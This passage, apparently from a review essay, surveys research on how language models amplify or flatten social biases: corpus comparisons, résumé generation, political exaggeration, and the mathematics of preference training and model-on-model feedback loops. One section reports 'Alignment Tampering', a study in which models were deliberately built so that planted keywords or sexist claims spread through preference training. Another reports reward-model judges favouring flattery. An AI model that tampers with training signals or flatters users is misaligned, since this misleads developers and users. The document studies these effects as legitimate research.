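An earlier study, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), found a much weaker match between a corpus and the models trained on it. It used The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on that collection. The study counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial and gender groups. It then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually from a particular group.

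In The Pile, White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models ranked either White or Black people first for most diseases, and their top-ranked group often differed from The Pile's. Indigenous people ranked second to last in The Pile for 86 diseases, while the models nearly always ranked Hispanic people second to last. For gender, larger models matched The Pile less closely than smaller ones.

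The models' rankings matched reality even less, and for 15 diseases with official US prevalence figures, their correlation with the real rankings was close to zero. They usually correlated better with The Pile, especially for gender, which suggests that the text influenced the models more than the medical facts did.

Part of the mismatch may come from how mentions were counted. Chen and colleagues did not use software that could tell "white" people from "white blood cells" because it was too slow for a corpus of this size. In text about diseases, this could add many false mentions of White people.

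The study's test sentences may also be unreliable. Llama 2, a larger model trained on other data, ranked Black people first for all 89 diseases in Spanish and White people first for all 89 in Chinese and French. Since the top group in each language never changes with the disease, it probably depends on how likely the group's name is to appear in that sentence according to the model, and has little to do with medicine. Even with reliable sentences, the study couldn't show amplification, because it compares rankings and not the size of the gaps.

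### Women's ages online and in ChatGPT's résumés

Most researchers can't access the training corpus, so they use real-world statistics instead. The largest recent example is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025). The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work, but women looked younger than men across about 1.4 million pictures and videos from five sites, including Google, YouTube and the film database IMDb. Among celebrities, whose true ages the researchers knew, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

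The direct comparison with the census covers only Google Images. It is limited to five broad industries because the census does not publish age by both gender and occupation. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images. The comparison is rough because the image averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it, while the census counts workers.

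The study also covers nine language models, including older tools for representing single words. These models represent each word or sentence as a position in a mathematical space, where similar meanings lie close together. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how close 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chief of staff", lay to male or female and to young or old. In GPT-2 Large, categories closer to male also tended to be closer to old, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

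They present this as evidence about online text, treating the model as a summary of the billions of words it learned from. That is a reasonable way to study the internet if the summary is faithful. But it can't show whether the model amplifies bias in the text, because the method depends on the model reflecting that bias accurately.

In the last part, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. Résumés written without a name fell in between. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants did better, and each year of age helped men about 0.04 points more than women, or roughly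 one point more over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men.

| What the study measured | What it was compared with |
|---|---|
| Ages in Google Images, by industry | US census |
| Links between gender and age inside nine language models | Mainly each other |
| ChatGPT's résumés for women | Its résumés for men, and for unnamed applicants |
| Age estimates by people who had just searched for images of jobs | Estimates by people who had searched for things like apples |

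None of these comparisons uses training text. The résumé result shows that ChatGPT treats names unequally and produces a gap that is absent from the census. When the paper states that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, the baseline must be either equal treatment or the census. ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years is much smaller than the gaps in the celebrity images. Résumés and celebrities are too different for this to prove that the model reduced the bias, but it doesn't support the claim that the model amplified bias in online material.

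The image-search experiment studied amplification in the beliefs of 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job gave age estimates for people in that job that were 5.5 years lower than the estimates of those who uploaded a picture of a man. Because participants chose the pictures themselves, some of that gap may reflect what they already believed.

### Exaggerating what groups think

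Another way to test for amplification is to ask people about themselves, ask a model about people like them, and compare the differences between groups in the two sets of answers. The baseline is then the human answers, again not the training text.

Psychologists have a theory that people exaggerate such differences because they overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population. Because red hair is at least five times as common in this group, people correctly believe that it is more common there but overestimate how many have it.

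Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same error in six models. They used ten questions from a US election survey, most with seven-point scales. On health insurance, for example, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on the scale, and the models had to place each party. If *R* and *D* are the average positions that Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves, then

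model's position for Republicans = *R* + γ(*R* − *D*).

A γ of zero means the model is accurate, and a γ of 1 means it overshoots by the full distance between the parties' averages. The survey's human respondents also guessed where the parties stood, and their average γ was 0.44. The models' averages ran from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If Republicans averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9 and GPT-3.5 would place them at about 6.2.

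Some of this overshoot may not be an error. The respondents described themselves, but the models described "the Republican Party", and a party's politicians can hold more extreme positions than its voters. The people who made the human guesses answered the same question as the models, so their guesses are the fairer comparison. The models still exaggerated more than these people did, though γ varied so much between questions that the smallest differences could be chance.

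On a separate questionnaire about moral values, five of the models exaggerated Republican positions and Llama 3 8B understated them (γ = −0.33). Prompts that mentioned stereotyping or asked for reasons often reduced exaggeration. On a related measure of exaggeration, asking GPT-4 for reasons lowered its score on the political questions from 115 to 33, but warning Llama 3 8B about stereotypes raised its score from 11 to 17.

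Training text contains a great deal about Republicans and Democrats, so Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) chose a subject with no ready-made stereotypes. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 300 people wrote down the objects, ideas and feelings that inkblots and abstract paintings brought to mind. Other participants and two models predicted what members of paired groups would write, such as men and women, Republicans and Democrats, or morning and night people. A language model then classified the responses by group from the words alone, with 50% accuracy meaning that the groups were indistinguishable.

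| Whose words (GPT-4o mini as the judge) | Accuracy across the five pairs of groups |
|---|---|
| People's own associations | 49–60% |
| People's predictions about groups | 65–78% |
| Llama 3.2's predictions | 79–97% |
| GPT-4o mini's predictions | 85–99.9% |

People's answers barely differed by group, but people expected them to, partly because the instructions falsely told them that research had found differences. The models predicted far sharper contrasts. Zhao and colleagues call this hallucination rather than exaggeration because the models' contrasts did not enlarge any tendency in people's own answers.

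A language model used as the judge probably sorts the words by its own stereotypes, so it could miss a real difference between men and women that no stereotype describes. It may also recognise its own predictions easily. With Llama as the judge, accuracy on GPT-4o mini's predictions about men and women fell from 85% to 71%. That was still higher than the 64% for human predictions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge.

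### The same person as a profile and in conversation

A model's tendency to exaggerate also depends on how it is given information about a person. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions. In one condition, the prompt listed facts such as age, education, occupation and continent. In another, it contained a conversation about careers or investments in which the same facts came up naturally.

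The measure was the distance between groups in a model's answers divided by the distance between the same groups in the survey. With profiles, this ratio was above 1 in five of the seven models, which means that those models exaggerated the differences between groups. With conversations containing the same facts about the same people, it was below 1 in five of the seven, which means that those models understated the differences.

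Zhong and colleagues also report a separate measure, the homogenisation rate, which is how often a model's answers for a person are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. The human baseline is about 50%. The models' rates ranged from 28% to 83% with profiles and from 20% to 72% with conversations. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% with profiles to 32% with conversations.

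A high homogenisation rate is not necessarily a mistake. If you know only a few demographic facts about someone, the group's typical answer is usually your best guess. The same reasoning doesn't justify exaggerating the distances between groups, since good guesses would preserve the real distances. The two measures can also vary independently, because a model could give everyone in a group the same answer while placing the groups as far apart as they really are.

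The study's main weakness is that GPT-5 wrote the users' side of the conversations, and the models may respond differently to real people. A check on 80 real conversations supported the result about individuals for three of four models, but it did not measure differences between groups. The evidence for the reversal from exaggerating to understating group differences therefore comes only from synthetic conversations.

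### Flattened and widened gaps in simulated patients

Exaggeration and flattening can occur in the same set of answers. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to fill in mental health questionnaires as people from 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompts told the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms for each combination. The models gave 28,800 responses, and Keough compared their scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, with a national health survey.

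The models made every group he could compare too depressed, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. Adding each group's excess to its real average gives the models' average for that group, and comparing these averages gives the gaps between groups, here for cisgender patients and all four models combined.

| Gap in average PHQ-8 score | US population | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.14 |
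| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The racial gaps nearly vanished or reversed, the gap between women and men stayed about the same, and the income gap more than doubled. The racial figures are pooled from four models, two of which shrank each gap and two of which flattened or reversed it. A clinic that used such patients to plan its services would overestimate how much depression differs by income and miss the racial differences.

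The income result depends partly on the baseline. The low-income patients in the prompts were also enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and real people who fit both descriptions average 5.52 points, not 4.25. With that average as the baseline, the real income gap is 3.29 points. The models still widened the gap, but by less than half rather than more than doubling it.

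A similar objection applies to the inflated scores. Half the prompts presented the person as a patient at intake, and people seeing a clinician are more likely to be depressed than adults in general. When Keough used people entering treatment as the baseline, the simulated patients were no longer too depressed. But if the patient framing raised every group's score by a similar amount, it would barely change the gaps between groups, so the findings about race and income are more secure than the finding of overall inflation.

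## Whether training that rewards confidence favours the majority view

One suspected source of bias in chatbots is the stages of training that reward confident answers. The argument is that if a model scores better for giving a definite answer, it will learn to give the most popular one. Whether it does depends on how the rewards work, because rewarding confidence is different from favouring the majority.

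Suppose 70% of people would answer A to an opinion question and 30% would answer B. A model that reflected them would answer A 70% of the time. Each step between the training text and the finished chatbot can raise that figure, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### From probabilities to answers

Next-word training does not favour the majority view, at least in principle, because its penalty is lowest when the model matches the proportions in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. One simple change to a model would be to multiply the probability of every text above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If this change lowered the penalty, training could still make it, so the model would not have finished learning.

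A well-trained base model should therefore be roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, as expected, but the version trained further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its answers, was less so. The argument applies only to averages over many texts, so a base model can still be overconfident about a particular question.

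The software that picks the words can change this split without further training. Most such software has a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1, the split stays at 70/30. At *T* = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84/16 in favour of A. As *T* approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0. At *T* = 2, it narrows to about 60/40.

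### Marking answers right or wrong

Developers compare their models largely through tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring. Any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so training a model to do well on such tests rewards guessing.

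Rewarding correct answers also favours making the same guess every time. Suppose a model gives A a 70% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance, and each correct answer scores one point. Always answering A scores 0.7 points on average, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time scores only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In this case, the reward turns a 70/30 split between the answers into 100/0.

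However, the 70% here is the chance that A is correct, which may differ from the share of people who believe A. When most people hold a misconception, the marking scheme rewards the minority's answer. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Opinion questions have no answer key, so right-or-wrong marking can affect responses to them only indirectly, if models that learn to settle on one answer to factual questions do the same with opinions.

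Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than abstaining. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) This would discourage weak guesses but would not make answers more varied, because a model that did answer would still score highest on average by giving the most likely answer.

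### The arithmetic of preference training

Preference training affects opinions more directly, because its scores come from people's choices. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*) such that

*P*(raters prefer A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

If 70% of raters prefer A, then exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 70/30. Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is usually the same model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

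Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where π(*y*) is the new probability of answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase the total. This means that *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(*y*) gives

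π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

If there are two possible answers, A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A, training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (70/30) to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the trained model would then answer A.

| Reference model's split (A/B) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 84% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50/50 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
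| 30/70 | 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, the model and the raters lean the same way, and training combines their leanings into a stronger one. When β is 1, an evenly split reference model ends up with the same split as the raters. If the model leans just as strongly the other way, the leanings cancel, and the result is more balanced than either the model or the raters. So at β = 1, training amplifies a leaning only if the model and the raters share it. When the penalty is very weak, the raters' majority view prevails whichever way the model leaned before.

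These figures describe a model that has fully reached the optimum. Developers can stop training earlier, which weakens the effect.

The same formula shows what happens when raters reward confidence alone. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. Suppose the reference model answers A 42% of the time, B 18% of the time, and says that people disagree the other 40%. Raters choose either definite answer over this hedge 75% of the time, but have no preference between A and B. At β = 1, training changes the shares to 57% for A, 25% for B and 18% for the hedge. At β = 0.1, the hedge practically disappears, leaving about 70% for A and 30% for B.

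A has gained more percentage points than B, but the ratio between them hasn't changed, because both received the same bonus. A reward for confidence removes hedged answers, but it doesn't by itself favour the majority view over the minority view. That requires another influence, such as raters who prefer the majority view or a reward for correctness that A is more likely to earn.

### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

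In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. They argue that the penalty causes this by carrying the reference model's leaning into the result, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it.

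Each explanation accounts for part of the table. The differences between rows come from the reference model, and the figures rise from left to right because the penalty gets weaker. Removing the penalty would make matters worse, since Xiao and colleagues show that a model trained on reward alone would turn a 51/49 preference into 100/0.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every answer that has some probability in the reference model keeps some after training, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the remaining probability can be very small. In the top right cell of the table, the model would answer B about once in 11,000 replies.

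The penalty also doesn't force a model to amplify anything. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with the right reward, the same procedure reproduces a chosen distribution exactly. That reward is positive for answers the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. But a developer must know the desired proportions to calculate it, and ordinary comparisons between answers don't correct for what the reference model already favours.

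Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The model then maximises the average of *r*(*y*) − log π(*y*), and the optimum is π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*)). If raters split 70/30 between two answers, the trained model does too, whatever the reference model did. A model trained with the plain form of this correction fails to produce natural language, so they apply the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

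To test this, they generated two answers to each prompt and measured how far the trained model's relative probabilities for the answers diverged from the reward model's preferences, with zero meaning a perfect match. The correction reduced the divergence by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

Those figures are for β = 1. With β at 0.1, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell only from 1.53 to 1.33 at the best setting. The average answer grew from 131 to 256 tokens. Entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell slightly from 0.92 to 0.90, so the model matched the reward model more closely without giving more varied answers.

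The test also compares two particular texts, whose probabilities depend on more than the opinions they express. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be why the reference model's relative probabilities were so often close to 0 or 1. If so, some of the collapse they measured is due to differences in length rather than opinion.

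Matching the raters is not always desirable either. If 30% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matched them perfectly would give it 30% of the time. The correction makes most sense for matters of taste and opinion, and even then the model matches the raters, who may not resemble the public.

### What raters and reward models favour

A reward of 70/30 also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Ten raters who each choose A seven times out of ten produce the same score as seven who always choose A and three who always choose B. In the second case, the same three raters can lose every time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that when developers pool everyone's comparisons, a group's influence depends on how much of the dataset it supplied.

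More than one answer to a question can have majority support. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia which answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. A procedure that keeps only the winning answer would discard others that most participants accepted. The sample is small, but the point applies whenever training ranks answers against each other instead of judging whether each is acceptable.

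Raters can also strengthen a model's existing leaning without having any opinion on the question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They treat the base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is and write the reward, leaving out a noise term, as

*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜ(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*),

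where *r*ₜ(*y*) is how useful the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*ₜ(*y*)/β).

If A and B are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and training raises the reference model's odds to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, that squares the odds and turns a 70/30 split into 84/16, even though no rater prefers the content of A.

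Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much collapse that preference causes. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't put the estimates directly into the formula. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be easier to predict. If so, some of the apparent preference for typical text is a reasonable preference for clearer writing.

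The reward model can add its own errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward model therefore tended to favour features that people mildly disliked, reversing their preferences rather than amplifying them.

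Flattery matters most for opinions. Language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A model trained on such judgements would move towards the user's opinion, which could as easily be a minority view as a majority one.

Preference training can spread a bias that the raters reject. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built a model that tended to mention a particular keyword in its better answers. Raters' choices record which answer they prefer but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the keyword as well as quality. The keyword appeared in 19% of answers before preference training and in nearly all of them afterwards. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the version without the keyword in 79% of pairs with similar content.

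Hahm and colleagues found the same effect with more harmful content. They built models whose better answers contained sexist or populist claims, and picking the highest-scoring of several answers made those claims more common. This selection did not amplify bias when quality and bias were unrelated. Because they created the link between quality and bias deliberately, the experiment shows that selection can amplify bias, but not how often such links arise by accident.

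### Tests with opinion polls

Opinion polls provide a human baseline for testing these predictions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read the models' probabilities for the answer options directly, so sampling temperature did not affect the results. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people's answers varied even within one political party. The model's approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%.

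On contentious topics, however, its answers came closest to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, so they were not simply those of the American majority. The base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. OpenAI had described an earlier group of its raters as mostly young and college-educated.

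This pattern fits the arithmetic, in which the raters' majority matters more than the public's. Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm the cause, because OpenAI had not published the data or the raters' details for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning did not have the same effect on every model. All nine models are now obsolete, and the study is mainly of historical interest as the source of the 99% figure.

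A more recent experiment tested separately whether a model can describe a distribution and whether it can follow one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

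They tested OLMo 2, a successor to the open model that Thaler and colleagues studied, after each stage of its training to find where this failure comes from. Each score is the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers, averaged over five requests. A model that always answered A would score 0.30 on the 70/30 request.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance |
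|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference tuning | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Every stage of training made the problem worse, even supervised tuning, which involves no preferences between answers. Training on checkable answers, the stage closest to right-or-wrong marking, added the least, but it also came last and might have had a larger effect if it had come earlier.

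Preference training can't be the only cause of the increase in distance. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for a version of Mistral that its developers had described as tuned only on example answers. These results complicate the usual account of how the stages differ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised tuning tends to spread probability over all the common answers, while reinforcement learning can settle on one.

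Extra training in general doesn't seem to be the cause either. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model with much more training on code did slightly better than the original, at 0.168 against 0.203. The assistant version scored 0.540. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the general pattern on the 70/30 request, which it followed almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15 for its base model. It did worse than the base model on the other four requests.

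The chat format may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures. But in one experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only how much of the tuning they mixed into the base model. The distance grew as they added more, so the change in the model must account for at least part of the effect.

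They then simulated a survey by asking GPT-4o to answer 100 opinion questions as each of 100 invented people. The distance between the combined answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o to estimate the public's answers in a single request, with no invented people, the distance fell to 0.22.

In a smaller check, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 repeats. A real person would usually repeat an answer too, so this is not necessarily a fault. The failure is that the model's answers for 100 different people do not come close to reproducing the spread of opinion in the country.

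So minority answers can survive in a model that never gives them when asked for a single answer. Zhang and colleagues use this in their remedy, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities. Models asked to name a US state kept giving California and Texas, but when they were asked for a distribution, the results closely matched how often each state appears in a large web corpus. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method does no better than asking for all the possible answers.

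### Repetition without a majority

A model can favour an answer that isn't popular with people. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

The names in model-written fiction show the same pattern. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Under ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Names such as Elara and Elias appear far more often in model output than in human writing. When the prompt banned the usual names, the models concentrated on new ones.

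These habits can come from a small part of the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research that traced stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A few thousand post-training examples may affect these habits more than what is common in the rest of the corpus.

The best-known study of repetition, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For a prompt requesting a metaphor about time, most answers from 25 models were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group of answers were about weaving.

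Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt will inevitably resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of random answers to different prompts, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20–32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained.

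They also labelled what time was compared to in 750 new answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Other images, including sculptors, pickpockets and weavers, were much less common, and some answers offered several. This is heavy concentration, but rivers are an old image for time, and human writers might choose them often too. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so the figure can't show whether the models amplify a human habit or reflect it.

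### When more training restores variety

Further training can also reverse a collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If people split 70/30 between A and B, this chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and for a model that always answers A it is 1. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives 1.72. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

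They trained four small assistant models further on real people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four had begun with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Further training moved both the more varied and the less varied models towards the human level.

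Their mathematics explains why a model's answers can be either less or more varied than the target. When a model learns from only a small sample, random errors tend to make its answers too concentrated. But the model also keeps some of its earlier tendencies, and if those put probability on answers that people rarely give, they can outweigh the effect of the random errors and make the model's answers too varied. The difference in variety must shrink towards zero as the model's distribution approaches the target.

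This result concerns supervised tuning on answers from the population the model is meant to match. Preference training usually has another goal, and more preference data would not remove the amplification in the formula above. The evidence is also mixed on which stage of training reduces variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which preference training made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully affect the variety of answers to instructions. Another study found that the largest loss came during supervised tuning in some model families and during preference tuning in others.

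Like the distance from an even split, this ratio doesn't show which answer the model favours. If 70% of people chose A, a model that chose A only 30% of the time would still get a perfect score. Training can produce such reversals, as preference tuning did for engineers in OLMo.

### Opinions and decisions

When a model's opinions collapse, people who ask the same question tend to get the same answer, and a view held by 30% of the public may hardly ever appear. The surviving view is often one that the model and its raters share, but it can also come from the raters alone, from a preference for familiar wording, or from a small set of training examples. Whether it is the majority view depends on which population it is compared with. Researchers who use a model to study public opinion should ask it for the whole distribution of views and still check the result against a real survey.

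Collapse does not predict whether a model will discriminate when it makes decisions. Suppose a hiring model gives applicants from one group a 90% chance of a recommendation and equally qualified applicants from another group a 70% chance. If the software samples in proportion to those probabilities, the groups' recommendation rates differ by 20 percentage points. If it always takes the most likely answer, it recommends all of these applicants and the gap disappears.

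Now suppose the two groups' chances of being recommended are 52% and 48%. Sampling produces a gap of only 4 points, but a model that always picks the most likely answer recommends everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. In both examples, such a model gives every applicant in a group the same answer, so a measure of variety within each group would give the same score whether the model treated the groups equally or completely excluded one of them.

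## Testing whether bias grows when models learn from model output

Developers train new models on web text, some of which now comes from chatbots. A bias in one model's output can therefore enter the next model's training data, and the next model may amplify it.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 through a detector of AI-written text. They found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of all the pages, and in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, says only 10–15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% figure may not hold for undated pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new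 websites by mid-2025. The two studies used different archives, but both used detectors from the same company, Pangram.

### The loop in numbers

A model learns from a body of text and writes new text with a slightly larger imbalance than the original had. Some of the new text enters the next model's training set, so that model learns the larger imbalance and adds its own distortion.

Suppose 70% of the surgeons in human text are men, and every model writes surgeons as men 4 percentage points more often than its training text does.

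| Model | Men, if model output replaces all the text | Men, if half the text is still human |
|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 74% |
| Second | 78% | 76% |
| Third | 82% | 77% |
| Fourth | 86% | 77.5% |
| Fifth | 90% | 77.75% |
| Eventually | 100% | 78% |

With no human text, the eighth model writes only men. With half the text still human, the third model learns from a mixture that is (70 + 76)/2 = 73% men, and the share of men soon stops growing. If *h* is the human share of each training set and *d* is the distortion per round in percentage points, the share of men in model output settles *d*/*h* points above the share in human text. That is 8 points when half the text is human, 20 points when a fifth is, and 4.4 points when 90% is, which is roughly the human share of the July 2026 pages.

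This reassuring result holds only if the human text stays the same, but that text may change if people adopt a model's preferences. The result also assumes that every model distorts its training text in the same way. A model that matched its training text would add no bias for later models to compound, and one that overcorrected a stereotype, as the preference-tuned OLMo did for engineers, could push later models toward the opposite bias.

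### When a loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a more general version of this limit. In their loop, each new training set contains all the earlier data plus *m* new human-labelled examples and *k* examples labelled by the latest model. They call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the model's bias differs on average from that of its training data by at most δ, whatever the labels in that data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total amplification can never exceed

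((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × δ.

When half the new examples are human, this is 2δ, or 8 points in the example above.

They tested the bound on imSitu, the photo dataset from the 2017 cooking study. For activities associated with women in its labels, the share of women was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when the model supplied half the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. The share of men also rose for activities associated with men.

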